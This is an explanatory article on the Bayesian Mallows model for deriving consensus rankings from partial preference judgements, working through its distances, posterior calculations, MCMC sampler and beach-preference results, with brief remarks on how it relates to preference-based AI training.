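# Bayesian consensus rankings from partial human preference judgements, and their use in training AI on preferences

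## How partial judgements and a shared ranking are related in the model

A consensus ranking is a single ordering of items that represents the judgements of many people. Tasting panels, electorates and film sites all need one. Developers who train AI systems on human preferences need one too, because people compare a system's answers and training then favours the kind they liked. The simplest methods average ranks or count votes. A Bayesian method treats the shared ranking as unknown and gives every possible ordering a probability, so its result includes a measure of how certain the shared ranking is, given the judgements. The Bayesian Mallows model is one such method, built on a formula that makes a person's own ranking less likely the further it is from the shared one.

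People usually judge only some of the items to be ranked. *Model-based learning from preference data* (Liu, Crispino and colleagues, 2019) describes an online course in which thousands of students mark one another's exams. Each student ranks a few exams, several students see each exam, and the university wants one ranking of all the exams so that it can give the top 5% an A. The students are usually called assessors, and the exams are called items. There are N assessors and n items. An assessor may order a few items, name a top five, or only pick the better of two. This last kind of judgement is a pairwise comparison, written A ≻ B when A is preferred. Averaging the ranks would order the exams but would not show how reliable the order is, which an examiner needs to know when an exam is near the border between an A and a B.

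Bayesian inference provides that measure, as an example with two items shows. The shared ranking is either AB or BA. Suppose that each person agrees with it with probability 2/3. A statistician with no initial opinion gives each ranking a prior probability of 1/2. Someone then prefers A. The likelihood of that answer is 2/3 if the shared ranking is AB and 1/3 if it is BA. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives 1/3 for AB and 1/6 for BA. Rescaling these to add up to one gives the posterior, 2/3 for AB and 1/3 for BA. If a second person also prefers A, the posterior for AB rises to 4/5. Inference with the Mallows model uses the same calculation over many more rankings, with a fuller account of how people come to disagree.

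### Three distances between rankings

The model starts from a distance, a number that measures how far one ranking is from another. For example, with the best item listed first, items A, B and C have ranks 1, 2 and 3 in the ranking ABC, and ranks 2, 3 and 1 in CAB.

- The Kendall distance is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. Here A–C and B–C are reversed and A–B is not, so the distance is 2.
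- The footrule distance is the sum of the absolute rank differences: 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.
- The Spearman distance is the sum of the squared rank differences: 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

The distances from ABC to all six rankings of three items are these:

| Ranking | Kendall | Footrule | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ACB | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| BAC | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| BCA | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| CAB | 2 | 4 | 6 |
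| CBA | 3 | 4 | 8 |

Under the footrule, CAB and the complete reversal CBA are equally far from ABC, but under the other two distances CBA is farther. Spearman's distance squares each displacement, so one large displacement counts more than several small ones with the same total. These differences matter because choosing a distance amounts to choosing a voting rule.

### The Mallows probability

Write ρ for the consensus ranking, R for one assessor's full ranking and d(R, ρ) for the distance between them. The Mallows model gives R the probability

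P(R | ρ, α) = exp(−(α/n) · d(R, ρ)) / Z(α)

The agreement parameter α sets how closely assessors follow the consensus ranking ρ. At α = 0, all rankings are equally likely. As α grows, nearly all assessors' rankings come to match ρ exactly. Dividing by the partition function Z(α), the sum of the exponential term over all n! possible rankings, makes the probabilities add up to one.

With three items, the Kendall distance and α = 2.08, the factor exp(−α/3) is 1/2, so each additional reversed pair halves a ranking's probability. If the consensus is ABC, the six rankings in the table have weights 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, which sum to Z = 2.625. An assessor therefore reproduces the consensus with probability 1/2.625, or 0.38, and reverses it completely with probability 0.05.

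Z would be the same if the consensus were CAB. The distances from CAB to the six rankings are still 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, but they belong to different rankings. One can rename the items so that any chosen consensus becomes "first, second, third" and so on. If renaming leaves every distance unchanged, as it does for all three distances here, the sum runs over the same list of numbers whatever ρ is. Statisticians call such distances right-invariant, and *BayesMallows* (Sørensen, Crispino and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a software package for fitting the model, allows only these. Z therefore cancels when one compares two candidate consensus rankings at the same α, and a computer can tabulate it for a range of α values before processing any data.

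For the Kendall distance, Z is the product of the n factors 1, (1 + q), (1 + q + q²) and so on, where q = exp(−α/n). In the example, this gives 1 × 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625. The footrule and Spearman distances have no such short formula, so with many items one has to approximate Z.

The same α implies weaker agreement between neighbouring items when there are more items to rank. Under the Kendall distance, an assessor agrees with the consensus on the order of two neighbouring items with probability 1/(1 + q). With α = 2.08, that probability is 0.67 for three items but 0.53 for fifteen, barely better than chance. In *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy studied how the character of Mallows rankings changes as items are added, found that real data behave differently, and warned experimenters about the difference. An α estimated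 for one set of items should not be used for a set of a different size.

### Priors, missing ranks and the posterior

A Bayesian analysis needs priors for both unknowns. In *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014) gave every consensus ranking the same prior probability, 1/n!. They noted that someone who already has a ranking ρ₀ in mind could instead use a Mallows distribution centred on ρ₀ as the prior. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary assessor who submits ρ₀. *Informative extended Mallows priors in the Bayesian Mallows model* (2019) extends this approach with priors that draw on experts, published literature or earlier data.

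For α they used an exponential prior, π(α) = λ·exp(−λα), with λ at 0.1 or 0.05. Its mean is then 10 or 20, so it is fairly flat over the relevant values of α, which were typically below 5 in their applications. They tested the effect of this choice on simulated rankings of 20 items by varying λ from 0.1 to 10. The posterior for the consensus hardly changed. The estimate of α got worse in only one case, where the data from 20 assessors who agreed weakly could not outweigh the strongest prior.

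If every assessor j has supplied a full ranking R_j, the joint posterior of the two unknowns is

P(ρ, α | R_1, …, R_N) ∝ π(ρ) π(α) · exp(−(α/n) · Σ_j d(R_j, ρ)) / Z(α)^N

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the total one". The data enter only through the total distance between the assessors' rankings and the candidate ρ. With a uniform prior, the ranking with the highest posterior probability (the MAP ranking) is therefore the one with the smallest total distance.

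Partial judgements need one more idea. The model supposes that each assessor has a full ranking of all n items and has revealed only some of it. This latent ranking is unknown, but the assessor's answers narrow it down: someone who said A ≻ B could hold any ranking with A above B. As Sørensen and colleagues put it, a latent ranking counts 1 if it is compatible with the answers and 0 if it is not. The probability of an assessor's answers is thus the sum of the Mallows probabilities of all compatible rankings. With S_j for the set of rankings compatible with what assessor j said, the posterior becomes

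P(ρ, α | answers) ∝ π(ρ) π(α) · Π_j [ Σ over R in S_j of P(R | ρ, α) ]

The same expression covers top-five lists, orderings of a few items and single comparisons. It doesn't work for an assessor who says A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, because no ranking is compatible with all three answers. Handling that case requires adding a model of mistakes.

The number of rankings makes this formula impractical to evaluate directly when there are many items. Three items have 6 possible rankings, ten have 3.6 million, fifteen have 1.3 trillion and twenty have 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Each candidate consensus also requires, for each assessor, a sum over every latent ranking compatible with that assessor's judgements. If an assessor has made only one comparison among fifteen items, half of the 1.3 trillion rankings are compatible. In practice, a computer draws a random sample from the posterior instead, but with three items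 the whole calculation fits on a page.

### Three assessors, three answers

This example uses the same items A, B and C, the Kendall distance and exp(−α/3) = 1/2, with α treated as known. Three people each answer one question. The first says A ≻ B, the second says B ≻ C, and the third says A ≻ C.

An assessor is more likely to agree with the consensus on the order of two items when they are two places apart in it than when they are neighbours. If the consensus is ABC, the rankings with A above B are ABC, ACB and CAB, with total weight 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75. Dividing by 2.625, the total weight of all six rankings, gives a probability of 2/3 that the assessor ranks A above B. The rankings with A above C are ABC, ACB and BAC, with total weight 2, so the probability that the assessor ranks A above C is 16/21, or about 0.76.

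*Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data* (Marden, 2017) describes a mechanism that explains the difference. An assessor judges each pair of three items separately, agreeing with the consensus order A, B, C with probability 2/3 each time, and starts again if the judgements form a circle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. Of every 27 attempts, on average 18 put A above C and 9 put C above A. Discarding the circular results removes 2 of the 18 and 4 of the 9, leaving 16 and 5, so the probability of placing A above C rises from 2/3 to about 0.76. For neighbouring items, discarding circles removes the same proportion of both answers, so the probability of agreeing with the consensus stays at 2/3.

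The likelihood of a candidate consensus is the product of three such numbers, one for each person. Every candidate has prior probability 1/6, so the posterior probabilities are these products rescaled to sum to 1.

| Consensus | A ≻ B | B ≻ C | A ≻ C | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 2/3 | 2/3 | 16/21 | 64/189 | 64/153 = 0.42 |
| ACB | 16/21 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 32/189 | 32/153 = 0.21 |
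| BAC | 1/3 | 16/21 | 2/3 | 32/189 | 32/153 = 0.21 |
| BCA | 5/21 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 10/189 | 10/153 = 0.07 |
| CAB | 2/3 | 5/21 | 1/3 | 10/189 | 10/153 = 0.07 |
| CBA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/21 | 5/189 | 5/153 = 0.03 |

After three consistent answers, the obvious ranking has a probability of only 0.42. The first column of fractions shows that after the first answer alone, A ≻ B, the most probable consensus is ACB, even though C has not yet been compared with anything. The answer A ≻ B is most likely when A and B are far apart, as they are in ACB.

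The rows with A above B add up to (64 + 32 + 10)/153, so the consensus puts A before B with probability 0.69. This does not mean that 69% of people prefer A to B. The probability that a new assessor answers A ≻ B is 0.58, the sum of each row's chance of that answer weighted by the row's posterior probability.

The figure of 0.69 reflects only uncertainty about the consensus, which more data can remove. The figure of 0.58 also reflects how much individuals vary around the consensus, and that variation would remain however much data was collected. If thousands more answers established ABC beyond question, the first figure would approach 1 and the second would approach 2/3. The examiner in the online course needs the first figure, while a shop predicting the next customer's choice needs the second.

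The latent rankings also yield predictions about people who have already answered. The first assessor preferred A to B and never saw C. The same sums over the three rankings compatible with that answer give a probability of 0.78 that this assessor would put A above C, compared with 0.65 for a new assessor. The probability is higher because the answer A ≻ B makes it more likely that this assessor ranks A high.

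All these figures depend on α. If assessors followed the consensus less closely, so that each reversed pair reduced a ranking's probability by a tenth instead of half, the posterior probability of ABC would fall to 0.20, only slightly above its prior probability of 1/6. If each reversal reduced the probability by nine tenths, the posterior would be 0.83. The three answers provide little evidence about which case is right, since they are at most a third more probable under perfect agreement than under none. With so little data, the result depends mostly on the prior for α. Vitelli and colleagues found that their results were insensitive to this prior, but they used at least twenty complete rankings, so their finding gives no reassurance about three comparisons.

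### Scores instead of rankings

The Bradley–Terry model, the main alternative for pairwise comparisons, contains no rankings at all. It gives each item i a real-valued score u_i and sets

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))) = μ_A / (μ_A + μ_B), where μ_i = exp(u_i)

Only differences between scores matter. If μ_A is twice μ_B, people choose A two times in three. Sorting the items by score produces a consensus ranking, but the ranking omits how far apart the scores are, since neighbours are always one place apart whether their scores are nearly equal or very different.

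The models also differ in whether it matters who gave each answer. Bradley–Terry in its basic form treats all comparisons as independent given the scores, so the data reduce to a table of how often each item beat each other item, pooled over everyone. If one assessor, rather than three, had given the three answers above, the table and every Bradley–Terry estimate would be the same. Under the Mallows model, the posterior probability of ABC would drop from 0.42 to 0.38. Someone who holds a ranking and has said A ≻ B and B ≻ C must also say A ≻ C, so the third answer adds information only if it comes from a different person.

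Pooling can also hide disagreement between judges. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) reports a test in which two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, comparing each pair of diets five times. One judge chose the first diet in one of ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven of ten. The combined counts for the three diets are 8, 12 and 10, and a test on the pooled data finds no notable difference, though the judges had marked and opposed tastes. A Mallows model with a single consensus ranking would not solve this problem, because it treats the judges separately but still assumes that their rankings scatter around the same consensus. Two groups with opposed tastes need two consensus rankings.

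With sparse data, the usual Bradley–Terry estimate, the set of scores that makes the data most probable, may also not exist, which Liu and colleagues count as a major drawback. It doesn't exist for the three answers about A, B and C, because A never lost and C never won, so pushing the scores further apart always improves the fit. The Mallows model would have the same problem if one estimated α by maximum likelihood, since a larger α would always fit better, so the comparison is not quite fair to Bradley–Terry. A prior solves this problem in both models, and Davidson and Solomon (1973), in *A Bayesian approach to paired comparison experimentation*, had already supplied one for the Bradley–Terry scores.

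Liu and colleagues tested the Mallows model and the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry scores to whole rankings, on a task with a known answer. Twelve people ranked twenty potatoes by weight, judging by eye, and the researchers then weighed the potatoes. The Mallows posteriors were more concentrated than the Plackett–Luce posteriors, and for most potatoes they were also about right. But most assessors had misjudged one potato. For that potato, the Mallows model with the Kendall or footrule distance concentrated its probability on incorrect ranks, while Plackett–Luce spread its probability over several ranks. Only one potato can be fifth in a ranking, a constraint that scores do not impose. The experiment was too small to establish which model is better, and the researchers did not set out to do so. It does show that a narrow posterior measures agreement among the assessors,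 who may all be mistaken.

Scores are more convenient than rankings for AI training because a function can compute a score for any item, whereas a ranking covers only the items already in it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a neural network, called the reward model, to compute such scores for answers that no one has compared. They then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly.

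### Origins

The idea of inferring a scale from comparisons comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone assumed that an item, such as a handwriting specimen or a weight, produces a slightly different impression each time a person judges it, and that these impressions follow a normal distribution around a fixed point on a mental scale. The distance between two items' points can then be inferred from how often one is judged above the other. Thurstone extended the law from one observer to a group, provided the group "is not split in some curious way".

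Two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, working on chess tournaments, proposed what is now called the Bradley–Terry formula. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952 while working on taste tests. Bradley later credited Zermelo with proposing it first, and wrote that the formula and Thurstone's law lead to very similar results in practice. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects further derivations, including one that identifies the formula as the simplest model meeting certain plausible conditions. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) lists sport, psychometrics and the alignment of AI systems with human preferences as fields that rely on it.

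Colin Mallows started from the same formula in 1957. He applied it to a scheme in which a judge compares all pairs and reports a ranking only once the comparisons are consistent, then simplified the pair probabilities until the only parameters left were a central ranking and a measure of spread. His two versions correspond to the Kendall and Spearman distances. In 1988, Persi Diaconis generalized the model to any right-invariant distance. For decades most work used the Kendall distance because its partition function is easy to compute, although finding the best-fitting consensus remained hard. Vitelli and colleagues made the Bayesian version practical for any right-invariant distance and for partial data, with a sampling algorithm that does not need to list all n! rankings.

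## Sampling a consensus from sixty people's comparisons of fifteen beaches

To try out their algorithm on pairwise comparisons, Vitelli and colleagues used fifteen pictures of tropical beaches that differed in whether people and buildings were in view. Beach 9 was very isolated, for instance, while beach 2 had a large hotel along the seafront. Sixty people each saw 25 random pairs of pictures, in random order, and chose the beach they would prefer for their next vacation. Fifteen beaches make 105 pairs, so each person judged less than a quarter of them. The beaches have no correct order to check the result against, unlike potatoes, which the researchers could weigh.

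Seven people skipped some questions, which causes no difficulty. Nine people gave circular answers, which no ranking can match, so the researchers removed these patterns. A later extension of the model keeps them and estimates how often people make mistakes. The version of the data that Sørensen and colleagues distribute with their software has 1,442 of the 1,500 possible comparisons, or about fourteen for each pair of beaches.

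The posterior is a joint distribution over the consensus ranking, the agreement parameter α and all sixty latent rankings. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples from it with a random walk. The computer starts from a guess at every unknown, then repeatedly proposes a small random change to one of them and either accepts or rejects it.

The computer uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule to decide which proposed changes to accept. In the rule's simplest form, the computer always accepts a change that raises the posterior probability. If a change lowers it, the probability of acceptance is the new posterior probability divided by the old one. Suppose ranking X is twice as probable as ranking Y. The computer then accepts every proposed move from Y to X, but only half of those from X to Y. Moves in the two directions balance only when the walk spends twice as long at X as at Y. In the long run, the time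 spent at each ranking is therefore proportional to its posterior probability. The rule uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so the computer never has to add up the posterior over all rankings.

Each round of the walk updates the sixty latent rankings and the consensus, and some rounds also update α. The order of these updates within a round does not affect the long-run result.

### Filling in each person's ranking

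Before sampling begins, the computer takes the transitive closure of each person's comparisons, adding every preference that follows from the stated ones. The first person in the beach data compared beach 2 only with beach 15, and preferred beach 15. The closure also puts beach 6 above beach 2, as Sørensen and colleagues point out. This must be because the person preferred beach 6 to beach 15.

Across all sixty people, the closure raises the number of preferences from 1,442 to 2,921, or from 24 to 49 per person. The added preferences make explicit what each person's answers already implied, so they rule out no further full rankings. On average, 56 of a person's 105 pairs remain undecided.

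The sampler fills these gaps by data augmentation: it treats each person's full ranking as an unknown and samples it along with the consensus. Each person starts with some ranking that is compatible with their answers. In every round, the computer proposes one change to it, using what Vitelli and colleagues call a modified leap-and-shift move:

1. The computer picks one item at random.
2. It finds the lowest-placed item that the person prefers to this one, and the highest-placed item that the person likes less. The new rank must lie between those two. If the person never judged the item, any rank will do.
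3. The item leaps to a rank drawn at random from the permitted ones.
4. The items that it passed each shift by one place to close the gap.

Suppose there are five items, A to E, the consensus is currently ABCDE, and α is 2. One person has said A ≻ D and D ≻ E, and their latent ranking is currently ABDCE. The computer picks D to move. D must stay between A, which is first, and E, which is fifth, so it can take rank 2, 3 or 4. If the computer draws rank 2, D moves above B and the proposal is ADBCE. The footrule distance to the consensus rises from 2 to 4.

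The computer accepts a proposed latent ranking R′ in place of R with probability

min{ 1, exp(−(α/n) · [d(R′, ρ) − d(R, ρ)]) }

which here is exp(−(2/5) · 2), or 0.45. If the computer had drawn rank 4 instead, the proposal would have been ABCDE. This matches the consensus exactly, so the computer would have accepted it without fail. Over many rounds, the latent ranking wanders through all the orderings that the person's answers permit and spends more time at those close to the consensus.

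The limits in the second step keep every proposal compatible with the person's answers. Without them, the computer would spend much of its time proposing rankings that it then had to reject. The limits are also the same before and after a move, so a move and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, and the simple acceptance rule needs no correction. Given the consensus and α, the sixty people's latent rankings are independent, so the computer can treat each person separately. If anyone had declared a tie between two beaches, the method would have ordered that pair at random in each round.

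A pair that someone never judged adds no extra vote for the consensus, even though the consensus helps to place the filled-in ranks. The sampler keeps redrawing those ranks, with as much scatter around the consensus as the current α implies. Averaging over these draws amounts to summing over the compatible rankings, as the posterior formula requires.

### Moving the consensus

The consensus ranking doesn't have to agree with any particular person's answers, so a plain leap-and-shift move is enough to propose a new one. The computer picks one item at random and moves it to a different rank, drawn at random from those at most L places away, where L is a whole number. The items in between shift by one place. The computer rejects more proposals when L is large, but it takes longer to explore the possible rankings when L is small. Vitelli and colleagues used L = 2 for the beaches.

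Suppose the consensus is again ABCDE, with L = 2. The computer picks A, which is first and can therefore leap to rank 2 or 3. The computer draws rank 3. A and C now share third place and no beach is first, so B shifts from second to first and C from third to second. The proposal is BCADE.

This move is easier to make than to undo. From first place, A has two ranks within reach, so the chance of proposing the move is 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10. From third place, A could leap to any of the four other ranks, so the chance of proposing the way back is 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20. Without a correction, the walk would leave the ends of the ranking more readily than it returned to them. The acceptance probability therefore includes the ratio of the two chances:

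min{ 1, [P(ρ | ρ′) π(ρ′)] / [P(ρ′ | ρ) π(ρ)] · exp(−(α/n) · Σ_j [d(R_j, ρ′) − d(R_j, ρ)]) }

Here P(ρ′ | ρ) is the probability of proposing ρ′ from ρ, and π is the prior, which cancels when it is uniform. The partition function Z also cancels, because α stays fixed during this step. If an item at rank r moves two or more places, P = 1 / (n × [min(n, r + L) − max(1, r − L)]), where the term in square brackets is the number of ranks the item can move to. Moving either of two neighbouring items past the other produces the same swap, so P for a swap is the sum of two such terms.

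The sum over assessors measures how much farther the new consensus is from everyone's latent rankings. Suppose three people have the latent rankings in this table. Only A, B and C have changed rank in the consensus, so only their rank differences affect the sum.

| Latent ranking | Differences of A, B, C from ABCDE | Differences of A, B, C from BCADE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABDCE | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | +4 |
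| BACDE | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| BDACE | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | −2 |

The total footrule distance rises by 2. With α = 2, the exponential term is exp(−0.8) = 0.45. Multiplying it by the ratio of the proposal probabilities, 1/2, gives an acceptance probability of 0.22. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and moves the consensus to BCADE only if the number is below 0.22.

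D and E contribute the same amount to the distance before and after the move, so the computer can ignore them. This saves little work with five items but a good deal with fifteen beaches and sixty people. With L = 2, a move changes the ranks of at most three beaches, so the computer recalculates at most 180 rank differences instead of 900.

The shortcut also works for the Kendall distance, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. The items that change rank always occupy consecutive places, so any other item stays above or below all of them, and only pairs among them can reverse. In the example, A has moved behind B and C, so only the pairs A–B and A–C need recounting. The first person in the table has A ahead of both, which adds 2 to the distance. The other two each have B ahead of A and A ahead of C, so they now agree with the ranking on A–B but disagree on A–C. Their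 distances don't change, so the total rises by 2.

The formula that Vitelli and colleagues print for this case has its inequality the wrong way round. It counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same order, so it would give −2 here instead of +2, and a program that followed it would drift towards rankings that people disagree with. The error is evidently only in the printed formula, because their simulations with the Kendall distance recovered the true ranking well, and the beach analysis used the footrule. An early version of the software had a related error. CRAN's *BayesMallows 2.2.7*, a log of changes to the package, records that this version applied the shortcut to the Cayley distance, the smallest number of exchanges of two items that turns one ranking into another. The shortcut fails there because that number depends on the whole ranking, and the developers now compute this distance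 in full.

### Updating α and running the walk

For the agreement parameter, the computer proposes a new value α′ by taking a random step in log α. This keeps α positive and makes the size of the step proportional to the current value. For the beaches the steps had a standard deviation of 0.1, so a typical proposal was within about 10% of the current α. The acceptance probability is

min{ 1, [Z(α)^N π(α′) α′] / [Z(α′)^N π(α) α] · exp(−((α′ − α)/n) · Σ_j d(R_j, ρ)) }

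The factor α′/α corrects for the longer steps that the log scale produces at large α. Raising α penalizes every departure from the consensus more heavily, which lowers the exponential term, but it also makes Z smaller, which raises the first ratio. If the latent rankings lie closer to the consensus than expected under the current α, the second effect is stronger and the sampler tends to accept increases in α.

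This is the only step in which Z does not cancel. Z has no short formula for the footrule distance, but it can be computed exactly for fifteen items. The distance between two rankings is then always an even number from 0 to 112, and mathematicians have counted how many rankings lie at each distance for up to 50 items. The computer therefore adds up 57 terms instead of one for each of the 1.3 trillion rankings.

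Vitelli and colleagues ran a million rounds and updated α once in every hundred. They discarded the first 100,000 rounds, known as the burn-in, because early rankings still reflect the starting guess. The computation took less than two minutes. Updating α less often than the rankings saves time with little loss of accuracy, since α is a single number and a few thousand values describe its distribution well. On the potato data, Sørensen and colleagues cut the running time from 4.2 to 2.0 seconds by updating α only every tenth round.

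With the exact Z, the walk is certain to reach the posterior if it runs forever, but analysts still have to judge when to stop. They plot each unknown against the round number and look for the point where it stops drifting and starts to fluctuate around a stable level. When Sørensen and colleagues did this for the beaches, α and the consensus settled within about 1,000 rounds. They also plotted individual people's latent rankings. For the first person, the lines for beaches 6, 15 and 2 moved up and down but never crossed, because that person's answers fix their order. The second person's answers imply no order between beaches 1 and 15, and their lines crossed freely.

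Such plots can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out, because a walk stuck among one set of rankings, with a better set out of reach, would look just as steady. Starting several walks from different random rankings and comparing them is a stronger check, and later versions of the software make this easy.

### What the sixty people preferred

Each recorded round holds a consensus, a value of α and sixty latent rankings, so most questions about the posterior can be answered by counting. For example, the probability that beach 9 is first is the share of rounds in which it was first. To report a single ranking, Vitelli and colleagues used what they call the cumulative-probability consensus. They gave first place to the item most likely to be first, then second place to the remaining item most likely to be first or second, and so on.

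For each beach, the table shows a rank, the probability that the beach has that rank or a better one, and an interval that contains its rank with 95% posterior probability. The last column gives the order the researchers obtained from a Bradley–Terry model.

| Rank | Beach | Probability of this rank or better | 95% interval | Bradley–Terry order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.81 | 1–2 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.00 | 1–2 | 9 |
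| 3 | 3 | 0.83 | 3–4 | 3 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.75 | 3–5 | 11 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.68 | 4–7 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.94 | 4–7 | 15 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.00 | 6–7 | 1 |
| 8 | 13 | 0.69 | 8–10 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.55 | 8–10 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 1.00 | 8–10 | 13 |
| 11 | 8 | 0.41 | 11–14 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.62 | 11–14 | 8 |
| 13 | 14 | 0.81 | 11–14 | 14 |
| 14 | 12 | 0.94 | 12–15 | 12 |
| 15 | 2 | 1.00 | 14–15 | 2 |

The isolated beach came first and the hotel seafront last. A plain list would make the order in between look much more certain than it is. Beach 8, for example, is placed eleventh with only a 0.41 probability of ranking eleventh or better, because every beach not yet placed had a lower probability. The intervals divide the beaches into four groups: the top two, the next five, the next three, and the bottom five. The data establish which group each beach belongs to, but much of the order within groups remains uncertain.

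The Bradley–Terry model puts beach 6 first instead of beach 9. The Mallows posterior allows for this, since it gives beach 9 a probability of 0.81 of being first and beach 6 nearly all of the remaining 0.19. Every position in the Bradley–Terry order lies within the corresponding Mallows interval, and the two orders differ only within the four groups. The researchers also tried PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. It agrees on the four groups and also puts beach 6 first, but it places three beaches outside their Mallows intervals. Without a true order for comparison, these results can't show which method is right, but they suggest that the four groups come from the answers themselves, while the exact order depends partly on the choice of model.

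The posterior mean of α was 3.38, with an interval from 2.94 to 3.82. At that value, swapping two neighbouring beaches in a ranking that otherwise matches the consensus multiplies its probability by 0.64, while swapping the first and last multiplies it by about 0.002. People therefore varied considerably in how they ordered beaches that were close together in the consensus, but hardly anyone would have reversed the whole ranking.

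The latent rankings show where individuals departed from the group. Beaches 6 and 9 are almost certainly in the consensus top three, and beach 3 most probably takes third place. Beach 5 is ninth in the consensus, but four people had a probability very close to 1 of placing it in their own top three. Sørensen and colleagues list the beaches that each of the first five people had a probability above 0.9 of placing in their top three. For the first person, these were beaches 6 and 11, while beach 9, the group's favourite, had a very low probability. For the third person, they were beaches 6 and 9. No beach reached the threshold for the second person, so recommending one to that person would require a few more questions.

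Just 25 comparisons can leave little doubt about someone's top three out of fifteen beaches, partly because of the transitive closure. If a person's answers put a beach above at least twelve others, directly or by implication, it must be in that person's top three, whatever the rest of the group thinks. This assumes that nobody makes mistakes. A mistake can be detected only if it contradicts the person's other answers, and with three quarters of the pairs missing, many mistakes would not. Nine of the sixty people contradicted themselves, so others probably also gave some answers that they would not repeat, and the closure draws further conclusions from those answers. The probabilities for individuals are therefore likely to be overconfident. Mistakes affect the consensus less, because about fourteen people judged each pair.

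### The BayesMallows package

Anyone can repeat this analysis with BayesMallows, a free package for the statistical language R that includes the beach data. Sørensen and colleagues published version 2.2.7 on CRAN, the public archive of R packages, on 20 January 2026. By November 2026, the developers' site had version 2.3.0, which had passed all its automatic checks. The package accepts full rankings, top-k lists, rankings with gaps and pairwise comparisons, including contradictory ones, and it offers six distances. Leap-and-shift is still the default way to move the consensus, with L set to about a fifth of the number of items. Users can instead choose a move that only swaps two items.

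The package gives slightly different results from the original paper. In the analysis by Sørensen and colleagues, the probability that beach 9 is first rises from 0.81 to 0.90, beach 13 drops from eighth place to tenth, and beach 7 takes eighth. CRAN's *Introduction*, a tutorial for the current version of the package, reports a third run in which beach 9 again has a probability of 0.90. The two later runs agree so closely that chance in the sampling is unlikely to explain why they differ from the first. A change in the code or the settings seems more plausible, though Sørensen and colleagues do not discuss it. The four groups are the same in all three runs. A posterior interval covers uncertainty about the consensus given the model and a correct program, so it does not include differences between programs.

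The tutorial also compares the cumulative-probability consensus with the MAP ranking, which here is the ranking that appeared most often in the sample. The two are identical except that beaches 12 and 14 change places. The two methods can even disagree about which item comes first. If the posterior gives ABC a probability of 0.4 and gives BAC and BCA 0.3 each, the MAP ranking is ABC. But B is first with probability 0.6, so the cumulative-probability consensus is BAC. The MAP ranking is the most likely to be entirely correct, while the cumulative-probability consensus uses all the sampled rankings to decide each place.

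The MAP ranking of the beaches has a posterior probability of only 5%. That is about 65 billion times its prior probability, so the answers were highly informative, but the ranking is still almost certainly wrong somewhere. In the same sample, the positions of beach 1 (seventh) and beach 2 (last) are practically certain. With many items, any complete order has a small probability even when most statements about single items are nearly certain, which is a good reason to publish the intervals along with the list.

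### A comparison with simpler methods

Nobody knows the true order of the beaches, so the beach data cannot show whether the Bayesian method finds a better consensus than simpler ones. Vitelli and colleagues therefore compared the methods on simulated data. They fixed a true ranking of ten items and drew complete rankings from 100 simulated assessors, using the Mallows model with the Kendall distance. They then estimated the consensus in several ways and repeated the experiment 50 times for each of four values of α.

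The simplest competitor was the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that in effect orders the items by their average rank. The PerMallows package looks for the maximum-likelihood ranking under the Mallows model, while rankcluster fits a different probability model. RankAggreg uses its own random method to search for a good compromise ranking. The table gives the average error, measured as the Kendall distance between the estimated and true rankings, divided by ten. An error of 0.1 means one of the 45 pairs is in the wrong order.

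| Method | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, cumulative probability | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Bayesian, MAP | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| PerMallows | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Borda count | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| RankAggreg | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| rankcluster | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The gain over the Borda count is small. At α = 2, the cumulative-probability consensus gets 1.7 pairs wrong on average and the Borda count gets 2.3 wrong. At α = 1, they get 5.3 and 5.4 wrong, a difference far smaller than the variation between repetitions, and the MAP ranking does slightly worse than Borda. At α = 4, all three are nearly perfect. How closely the assessors agree matters much more than the method. Going from α = 1 to α = 2 removes more than half of the errors with every method.

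Even the small gain at α = 2 owes little to Bayesian reasoning. With a uniform prior, the MAP ranking is the same as the maximum-likelihood ranking that PerMallows looks for, so in principle the two should have equal errors. They differ because PerMallows approximates that ranking with the Borda count, which is also why the PerMallows and Borda rows of the table are identical. Most of the improvement, from 0.23 to 0.18, comes from searching more thoroughly for the same ranking. Using the whole posterior to build the cumulative-probability consensus lowers the error only from 0.18 to 0.17.

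The test also favoured the Mallows methods because the data came from the model they assume. Vitelli and colleagues expected them to do better for this reason. Real assessors might have opposed tastes or make careless mistakes, and the simulation cannot show which method would perform better in those cases.

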